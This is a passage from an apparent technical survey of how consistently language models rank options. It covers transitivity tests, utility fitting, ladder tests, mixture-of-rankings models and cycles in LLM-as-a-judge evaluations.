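Many of the rankings also depended on which act came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, the two orders produced different rankings or different triads that violated WST. In eight combinations the model satisfied WST in one order but not the other, and in five the same was true of the mixture. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

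This comparison is strict, because a ranking of seven items changes if even one close pair switches order. But some changes were large. In Grok's fourth block, physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad, and most of the ranking reversed. Both orders produced a perfectly transitive ranking, so testing transitivity in only one order would not have revealed the problem.

### When to average

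The researchers then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, across the six blocks and two orders, and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now satisfied both WST and the mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, and their rankings of the other principles were nearly the same. Only Llama 4 still failed, with WST violations in 11 of 35 triads.

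The agreement is misleading. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's average ranking matched none of the rankings from its individual sets. Gemini's averages fit a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets did. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact, meaning that averaging created the apparent structure.

If every set is a mixture of rankings, their average is one too, because we can combine the mixtures. If the sets are not mixtures, their average may still be one, because their deviations can cancel out, as opposite cycles do.

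Averaging sets of choice probabilities can create or remove violations of weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C. The first set is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking ABC. The second is 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

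Averaging over the two orders can still show which option the model favours when the effect of position cancels out. But a user sees the options in only one order, so the average doesn't describe how reliable any particular answer is. Researchers should therefore test each order separately and report how much the answers differ before averaging.

Averaging over blocks is harder to justify because the questions differ between blocks. In one block, the violation of physical care is trapping cats, and in another it is a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. A model could reasonably rank these differently against disloyalty. Human raters also judged the violation of physical care more severe than the violation of loyalty in every block, so the average ranking may partly reflect how severe the examples are rather than how important the principles are.

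Averaging a model's answers across different wordings of a question can create violations of strong stochastic transitivity (SST). If the wording changes which ranking the model follows, the averages can form a cycle even though each wording satisfies SST on its own. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, both orders and random labels for the options, then repeated their test with the wording and order fixed. The violations remained, so combining different versions of the question did not fully explain them.

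## Whether one ranking explains a language model's choices

Song and colleagues tested language models on five gambles at a time, and Wasson and colleagues tested them on seven moral principles. *Utility Engineering* used a larger, more varied set of 500 outcomes, each a short description of a possible state of the world. They include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". For most experiments they repeated each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they combined the answers from both orders of presentation.

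Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. After each round, they fitted a utility function to the answers so far. They then chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

### Few cycles among 500 outcomes

To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled triads at random and calculated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell sharply as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss.

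More capable models also answered more decisively, which alone would reduce cycles. Even if the ranking is the same, random mistakes on 20% of comparisons produce cycles in 16% of triads, while mistakes on 1% produce them in only about 1%. The trend could therefore mean that larger models have better-ordered preferences, or that they express the same kind of ordering with less noise.

The researchers also tested whether a utility function could predict choices that they had not used to fit it. They used a version of the Thurstone model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

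p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model always predicts that the outcome with the higher average will be chosen more than half the time, so its predictions satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST). They can still violate strong stochastic transitivity (SST), because the amount of noise differs between outcomes. The fitted function correctly predicted a steadily larger share of held-out choices as the language models became more capable.

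Some evidence suggests that the fitted utilities are more than a summary of the model's answers. A simple linear function of a model's internal activations could predict them, and in larger models these predicted utilities matched the model's choices almost as well as the fitted ones did. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels and reworded questions. They predicted open-ended answers less reliably. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

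### Moving an option up a ladder

*Incoherent Values?* questions the conclusion that these choices come from coherent values. Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

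The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. One of these "ladders" starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The middle step is the original outcome, in which the person is happy for ten minutes, and at the top the person is happier than ever before. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100 whose order it could recover.

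They then tested 16 model configurations. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The models also chose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, with ten trials in each order. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose the ladder option at each step. The curve should never fall as the option improves, but on average only 59.5% of the curves met this condition.

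The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a language model whose choices one ranking didn't explain. When the alternative was saving an alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness less often than mild happiness, and the greatest happiness less often than the second greatest.

To see why a fall is inconsistent, suppose a model always prefers step 4 to step 3, but picks step 3 over the alligator 70% of the time and step 4 over the alligator only 30% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, with step 4 above step 3, step 3 above the alligator, and the alligator above step 4.

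If the curve falls from 90% to 70% instead, the majority choices are transitive, since the model still usually picks each step over the alligator. But the three probabilities around the cycle are 1, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.2. This exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2 by 0.2, the size of the fall, so no mixture of rankings could produce this curve.

This argument depends on the model itself preferring the higher step. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on is a useful check because it ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly, yet 41.4% of its curves fell at some point. The other 15 ladders account for 15% of its curves, so at least 26% of all its curves fell even though the model had ordered their ladders perfectly.

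### How much of the fall could be chance

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a probability. If trials are independent and the true chance of choosing the ladder option rises evenly from 0.2 at the first step to 0.8 at the last, the observed curve will still fall at least once about 81% of the time. If the true chance is 0.5 at two neighbouring steps, the observed rate drops from the first to the second about 44% of the time. Under these assumptions, a model with a good ranking could easily fail the test on most curves.

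The assumptions don't fit the experiment well, though, because the researchers set the temperature to 0. At that setting, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so repeating a question adds little random variation. The researchers also report that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. Chance is therefore a weaker explanation than it would seem from the number of trials alone. The paper describes a resampling test for chance but doesn't report the test's results.

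A temperature of 0 creates a different problem by exaggerating the size of a fall in the curve. A model that would otherwise choose one step over the alligator 51% of the time and the next step 49% of the time might choose the first in all 20 trials and the second in none. The curve would then drop from 1 to 0 even though the underlying preference had barely changed.

### Reasoning and model size

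The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of curves that never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of five models, most of all the three GPT-5.4 models, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by almost nine points. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. The researchers suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this.

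These results don't directly contradict the trend in *Utility Engineering*, which measured capability by test scores across many models from several generations. A newer small model can outscore an older large one.

The gains from reasoning are also hard to interpret, because a flat curve counts as a success. A model that chose the alligator at every step would pass, as would one that always chose the first option, which averages to 50% at every step. The researchers separately tested whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend. Reasoning made such trends less common in all six models. The share fell from 77.2% to 66.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 63.5% to 58.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be reasonable, because an alternative may be better than every step on the ladder, but such a comparison is easier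 to pass.

GLM-4.5 Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, has the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers scored it from token probabilities instead of written answers, so its curves may contain tiny falls that other models' curves would show as ties. Excluding this model raises the average from 59.5% to 62.8%.

Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning on, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion. The researchers attribute the difference to disagreement about freedom and religion in the models' training text. But they had only four ladders on life and species, three on freedom and one on religion, so the difference may be due to the particular examples they used.

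### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues tested the narrower claim that each model has one fixed ranking and its inconsistent answers are noise. They gave four sets of 50 items to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which American city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

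To allow for the apparent violations of SST that a limited number of answers produces, the researchers simulated a single ranking with noise and compared it with the real data in four steps:

1. They calculated each item's average probability of winning.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two items' averages. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell and gave 1/2 for a difference of zero.
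3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many answers per pair as in the real data.
4. They compared the mean SST deficit in the real data with the deficits in the simulations.

The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task, and the difference remained when the wording and order of the question were held constant. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

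The test uses an item's average probability of winning in place of its underlying score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. It also rejects only models in which every item has the same amount of noise, so it doesn't rule out the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*, which has one ranking of average utilities but lets the noise vary between items.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of an excess deficit. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations was tiny but statistically significant. Its excess on the driverless-car dilemmas was 0.086, over 400 times as large.

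### How many rankings

The researchers suggest that a model contains several rankings and draws on a different one each time it answers. Their model first picks a component at random according to fixed weights. It then either tosses a coin or chooses by that component's own Bradley-Terry scores. They allowed up to five components and summarised the weights w₁, w₂ and so on as an effective number of components:

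k = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

The effective number of components is 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two have equal weights. For human answers about the driverless car, the method gave components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of about 2.6. The largest component protects children and pregnant women, while the second tends to sacrifice them to protect doctors and executives.

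The models gave the following results.

| Model | Driverless car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

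*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Adding components makes a mixture more flexible, so it could fit the same data better without explaining the choices better. The researchers therefore left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and used the rest to predict the language model's choices on those pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking. It improved predictions most for half-lives and the driverless car, and made little or no difference for jokes and city populations.

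The exact numbers of components are less certain. In simulations, the method worked well for up to four components but less well for five, and four of the estimates in the table are above 4. The researchers also note that the method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

A mixture of rankings doesn't explain every violation, either. In eight of the 28 combinations, the method found a single component even though the answers still violated SST. On half-lives, Gemma 3 12B had an excess deficit of 0.041, but the method found one component and so did not represent the inconsistency as a second ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had about four components on half-lives but a smaller excess deficit, 0.021.

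### Inconsistent answers about facts

For jokes and moral dilemmas, several rankings could reflect different tastes or values in the text a model learned from. That explanation doesn't work for city populations or half-lives, which have a correct order.

Denver is the 19th largest American city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third, almost level with New York. The largest component ranks it 41st out of 50. Depending on which component produces the answer, Denver beats nearly every other city or loses to most of them. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. The researchers describe this as structured confusion, in which a model makes persistent mistakes about particular items instead of being slightly unsure about all of them.

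The paper's main text reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities violate SST in 5.7% of triads, but an appendix puts the figure at 42%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the overall rate is uncertain, though the case of Denver doesn't depend on either figure. The appendix reports lower rates for some other models, such as 12% for Gemma 4 31B.

On half-lives, three models had only one component, but this does not necessarily mean their rankings were correct. The researchers suggest that a model with partial knowledge may switch between several mistaken rankings, while a model with almost no knowledge uses a single uninformative one.

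### Prices that do not add up

Ford and colleagues used language models to estimate the preferences of an imaginary customer. They briefly described the customer to six models, for example as someone who mainly wants a low fare but will accept a less convenient flight. They then asked for the most the customer would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. They also gave the models two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

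The answers to the two questions should agree. Suppose a model gives $300 as the most the customer would pay for a flight that costs $220, and $400 as the most for a better flight that costs $360. The first flight is worth $80 more than its price and the second $40 more, so the second price would have to fall by $40 for the two offers to be equally good. If the model gives $70 when asked directly how far the price would have to fall, its answers differ by $30.

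In direct comparisons, the change from offer A to offer C should also equal the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. This requirement is stricter than transitivity because it constrains the amounts as well as the order.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the replies. For each model and customer description, they found the dollar values that came closest to reproducing all the answers. The table shows the root mean square of the remaining error.

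| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 |

The errors were 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Five models had statistically significant errors for all nine customer descriptions, and Qwen had them for four. Qwen's error for hotels was the largest of all, so its lower count doesn't mean it was more consistent. A real inconsistency is harder to detect when answers vary more from one trial to the next.

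Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the direct comparison differed significantly from the difference between the two maximum prices in 42% to 88% of cases. Adding up comparisons along a path produced significant errors in 6% to 69% of cases, and these were generally smaller. In a separate test on four paths, splitting a path into more steps made the errors larger. GPT-OSS's average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

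These errors rarely changed which offer ranked higher. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of 48 comparisons per model, and the path test found at most four such reversals in 96. A shopping assistant that needed only to pick the better offer would usually get the same answer either way, but one that used the dollar amounts to negotiate could be far off. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices are also known to depend on how the question is asked.

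### From a ranking to expected utility

Asking a model to choose between gambles, like asking it for dollar amounts, elicits more than a ranking. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory in the 1940s: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stays the same when we mix each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

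An agent can satisfy the first two axioms and violate the others. For example, someone might rank all gambles by their worst possible outcome. This ranking is transitive, but it makes any gamble with a chance of C exactly as bad as C, so no such gamble can match B.

If all four axioms hold, the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Utility Engineering* tested this by fitting a utility to each gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and comparing it with the weighted average for the outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with which party will win an election. This is a trend in the average error and doesn't show that any model satisfies all four axioms.

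### Why cycles can be rare when other tests fail

A model can have a low cycle rate and still choose inconsistently between many options of similar value. Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes and follows the ranking when two outcomes are more than 40 places apart, but otherwise chooses at random. It chooses randomly in about 15% of all pairs, yet only 0.9% of triads are cyclic. A triad can be cyclic only if at least two of its three pairs are within 40 places, and most triads are too spread out in the ranking for that.

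The ladder test checks for inconsistency where it is most likely. If a fixed alternative is about as good as all seven steps, and the model settles each comparison with one coin toss, the curve avoids falling only if every loss comes before every win. This happens in eight of the 128 possible patterns, or about 6%. A single fall also makes the whole curve fail. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six moves between steps, an 8% chance of a fall at each move would make about 40% of curves fail.

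This could happen even if the model compares the steps with each other almost perfectly. Two degrees of happiness differ in one obvious respect, but happiness and an alligator's life are hard to compare. The person who can't rank a career in law against one in music may be in the same position. If forced to choose, they might pick law at the lower salary but music when the law job pays $100 more. Their answers would form a cycle, but the cause would be a gap in their preferences. The ladder questions didn't let a model say that it had no preference, so some of the falls may reflect such gaps.

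The tests also differ in how often a model must follow its ranking. When Wasson and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.9, far fewer sets of choices about moral principles fitted one ranking. Even the higher threshold allows a model to choose one step of a ladder over the alternative every time and the next step up only 90% of the time. This violates SST, but a researcher who looked only at majority choices would miss it.

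The studies also mostly used different models, which makes it harder to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the tests. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B were tested both in *Utility Engineering* and in later studies. In the later ones, 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's curves fell at least once, Llama 3.3 70B's prices were inconsistent for all nine customers, and Qwen 2.5 14B violated SST on jokes, driverless cars, cities and half-lives. Running every test on the same models and outcomes would show whether the failures are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, as the coin-toss example predicts, or also occur when one option is clearly better.

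## Cycles in language models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others. The judge reads an instruction and two systems' answers to it, then picks the better answer. A system's win rate against another is the share of instructions on which its answer wins. Comparing every pair of 20 systems would take 190 match-ups, so leaderboards such as AlpacaEval compare each system with one fixed baseline and rank the systems by their win rates against it.

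Ranking models by their win rates against a single baseline relies on transitivity. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on 60% of instructions. If we count the baseline's win rate against itself as 50%, each choice of baseline gives a different ranking.

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
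| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

The win rates can form a cycle even if the judge's ranking on each instruction is transitive, as with the adviser's meeting places. The judge might rank the answers ABC on some instructions, BCA on others and CAB on the rest, perhaps because model A writes the best code, B the best essays and C the best summaries. To find out whether the judge itself is intransitive, we have to examine its choices on one instruction at a time.

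### How much the baseline matters

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested both levels using 20 systems' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They read the preferences of their main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, from token probabilities and averaged them over both orders of presentation.

The 20 systems' win rates contained no cycles, but their rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo tied when compared directly. Against Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Only 20% of the systems kept the same rank with every baseline.

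Rankings can change in this way even without a cycle, because a fixed baseline gives consistent rankings only if, whenever A beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every possible baseline. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this, but weak stochastic transitivity does not.

When the researchers used a single answer in a random order for each comparison, a cycle did appear. Qwen 1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. The cycle was very slight, with all three win rates between 50% and 52%.

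A baseline that is too strong or too weak can also give a poor ranking, even if the judge is perfectly transitive. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 systems as the baseline on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on every pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking from the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of systems differently, while the ranking from the worst, OpenAI's o3, ordered about 21 differently. o3 was the strongest system and beat all the others on roughly 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

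### Cycles on single instructions

Xu and colleagues used two measures for individual instructions, one of which is the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three systems' answers violate transitivity. They treated a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so violations include inconsistent combinations involving ties as well as strict cycles.

The second measures how far the preferences depart from a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with probability 0.75, or 3 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts odds of 3 to 1 for A over B. The researchers compared each pair's actual probability with the one predicted from the other two pairs, and combined the three discrepancies. This can detect an inconsistency even if the judge's choices form a ranking.

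With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, both measures were highest when the three systems were about equally good. The first measure also depended heavily on how ties were treated.

| Judge | Systems | Violations, near-even preferences as ties | Violations, without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Close together | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Far apart | 21.4% | 1.1% |
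| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Close together | 20.9% | 2.0% |

For systems that were close together, GPT-3.5 had more than twice GPT-4-Turbo's violation rate with the tie rule but a lower rate without it. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5's three choices on over 96% of instructions, so averaging over the two orders left many of its preferences close to 50%. The researchers suggest that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer answers, then determined which side of 50% each preference fell on. Such a bias can produce a perfectly transitive ranking.

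Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made its choices less sensitive to the order of the answers but also less transitive. When it compared three similar systems, the number of instructions on which changing the order reversed none of its choices rose from 217 to 301, while the number with transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning lowered transitivity for most of the ten models they tested. They suggest that a model may apply a different standard to each pair when it writes out its reasons.

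### Comparing every pair

To avoid depending on one baseline, Xu and colleagues compared every system with every other in a round-robin tournament and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. They then compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. After an adjustment for answer length, the Spearman correlation between the rankings rose from 95.0% with the fixed baseline to 96.4% with the tournament.

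Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% with the fixed baseline to 86.3% with the tournament. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so with 190 pairs, the number in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. In this experiment, the judge's preference for long answers distorted the ranking more than the choice of baseline did. Without the adjustment for length, the fixed-baseline ranking had 35 pairs in the wrong order and the tournament ranking had 30.

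A full tournament requires many comparisons, so the researchers also tried matching each new system with a few opponents of similar strength. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems, and the resulting rankings agreed with human rankings almost as well as those from the full tournament.

### Low averages and unreliable documents

In Gupta and Kumar's study, which used the SummEval collection of news summaries, low average rates of inconsistency hid the documents on which a judge was inconsistent. This was true for all four criteria: coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article.

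Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, but their cycle rates don't clearly support this. Averaged over the judges, the rate was about 2.9% for fluency and 2.1% for each of the other criteria. Averaged over the criteria, it ranged from 1.6% for Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% for Mistral Small. Their conclusion rests more on a separate test in which the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5. In that test, the criterion had a much larger effect than the judge on how far a score could be trusted.

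Reversing the fewest choices needed to remove the cycles changed each judge's agreement with human rankings of coherence by at most one of the 28 pairs of systems. Mistral Small ordered 13 pairs differently from the human ranking both before and after this change, barely better than chance. Removing cycles therefore did not fix its main problem, which was disagreement with people.

### Three judges of long answers

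*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers to questions and tested three models as judges on a sample. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of triads, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. The paper doesn't report the number of triads, so we can't tell how precise these rates are.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's much lower ones, because the denominators differ. Like Buchanan and Foster, Jahan and colleagues scored only triads whose first two choices formed a chain. If the order of the three answers was arbitrary, the three judges' rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. Llama 4 Scout's rate would then be close to Mistral Small's 4.1% for coherence.

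The measured rate also depends on what counts as a violation. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers. They counted inconsistent ties as violations, such as when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets of four or five answers contained at least one violation, and most violations involved ties. When they instead added the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and chose the most probable outcome, the rate fell to 4.4%.

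Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, also treated reversed choices as ties. Six judges compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triads, however, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C to the other. This is the coffee drinker's pattern, and it may mean only that the judge can't distinguish texts of similar quality.

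| Study and judge | Violations counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar, Llama 3.1 70B | Strict cycles | All triads | 0.8–3.3% |
| Jahan and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | Strict cycles | Triads whose first two choices form a chain | 12.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Cycles and inconsistent ties | Sets of four or five answers | 15.2% |
| Brocai and Becker, Gemma 3 4B | Strict cycles | All triads | 0.0% |
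| Brocai and Becker, Gemma 3 4B | Ties that don't carry over | All triads | 27.2–29.3% |

The two studies report very different rates for Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it different texts to judge, so their differing definitions may not explain the whole gap, but we can't tell from the figures whether the model was more consistent in one study than in the other.

### Training on a repaired ranking

Liu and colleagues tried to make a judge more transitive by repairing its training data. Their method, called REPAIR, has three steps:

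1. Estimate a ranking from people's comparisons. Each item's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appears in.
2. Generate every comparison that the ranking implies, in both orders of presentation.
3. Train the model on these comparisons instead of the original ones.

Suppose people prefer summary A to B, A to D, B to C, D to C, and C to A. These choices contain two cycles. A has two wins and one loss, for a score of 1/3. B and D each score 0, and C scores −1/3. The method therefore ranks A first, B and D tied, and C last. It reverses the choice of C over A, keeps the other four choices, and generates no comparison between B and D.

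The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B with human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons contained few cycles, so they first reversed 10% of the choices at random to simulate noisy data. The repair then increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-item sets without a cycle | Same choice after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
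| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

Training on the noisy comparisons produced most of the gain in transitivity and all of the gain in agreement with people. Repairing the comparisons increased transitivity further but barely changed agreement. This is plausible because the repaired comparisons come entirely from the noisy ones and contain no new human judgments.

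The larger number of comparisons doesn't explain the gain in transitivity. In a separate run with equal amounts of training data, the share of sets without a cycle rose from 92.4% with noisy data to 96.3% with repaired data, while agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. The trained model still often gave contradictory answers when asked which summary was worse instead of which was better, until the researchers added such questions to the training data.

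More transitive choices can help an algorithm that relies on transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, a sorting algorithm can place A above C without comparing them, so a cycle can make the ranking depend on which pairs are compared. In a test on search results, the repair raised the correlation between the sorted ranking and the reference ranking from 58.1% to 61.0%, although the model's agreement with the reference on individual pairs rose only from 74.7% to 75.0%.

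### Transitive judges can be wrong

A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, even if the longer answers were worse. Real judges can have a weaker form of this bias. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times and chose the longer answer in 248 of those cases.

Judges can also differ greatly in transitivity but only slightly in accuracy. Gemini's violation rate in that test was more than three times GPT-4o's, but Gemini agreed with people on 68.3% of choices and GPT-4o on 69.4%. A simple statistical model that compared weighted scores for qualities such as coherence and completeness also reached 68.3%, even though comparing fixed scores can't produce a cycle.

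The most accurate model can be the least transitive. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to compare the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, two at a time. GPT-4o had the lowest transitivity score, 89.1, and Qwen 1.5 110B had the highest, 96.9. Random choices would score 59.4. But when the models ranked all four answers at once, GPT-4o put the correct one first 83.7% of the time and Qwen 71.7%.

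The order of the models was different on other tests of consistency. When asked to rank the answers from worst to best, GPT-4o exactly reversed its original ranking 44.6% of the time, more often than any other model. Its ranking also changed less than Qwen's when the researchers removed an incorrect answer.

Brocai and Becker explain that transitivity violations may reveal little about a judge's ranking because most involve texts of similar quality. In a Bradley-Terry model, reversing a choice between two such texts has little effect on the fit, since both outcomes were almost equally likely. Reversing a choice between a very good text and a very bad one affects it much more. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, how consistently a judge kept its choice when two texts of very different quality were swapped had a correlation of 0.90 with how closely its ranking matched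 people's. The correlation for intransitivity was −0.61, which was not statistically significant, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

A judge whose preferences are transitive within one run may still rank the same items differently in the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge that drew a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle within a run, but its rankings would be worthless. They tested three models on deciding which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients doctors should see first. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They recommend measuring both cycles and changes between runs, but neither measure can detect a judge with the same bias in every comparison.

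## Testing the beliefs of language models

Language models also give probabilities, for example that a claim is true or that a share price will fall. Before testing whether these probabilities are consistent with each other, we have to decide what counts as a model's credence.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. Another is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of each reply. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence in p as

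cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p, such as "yes" or "indeed", when we ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that dissent. If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In practice, we can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

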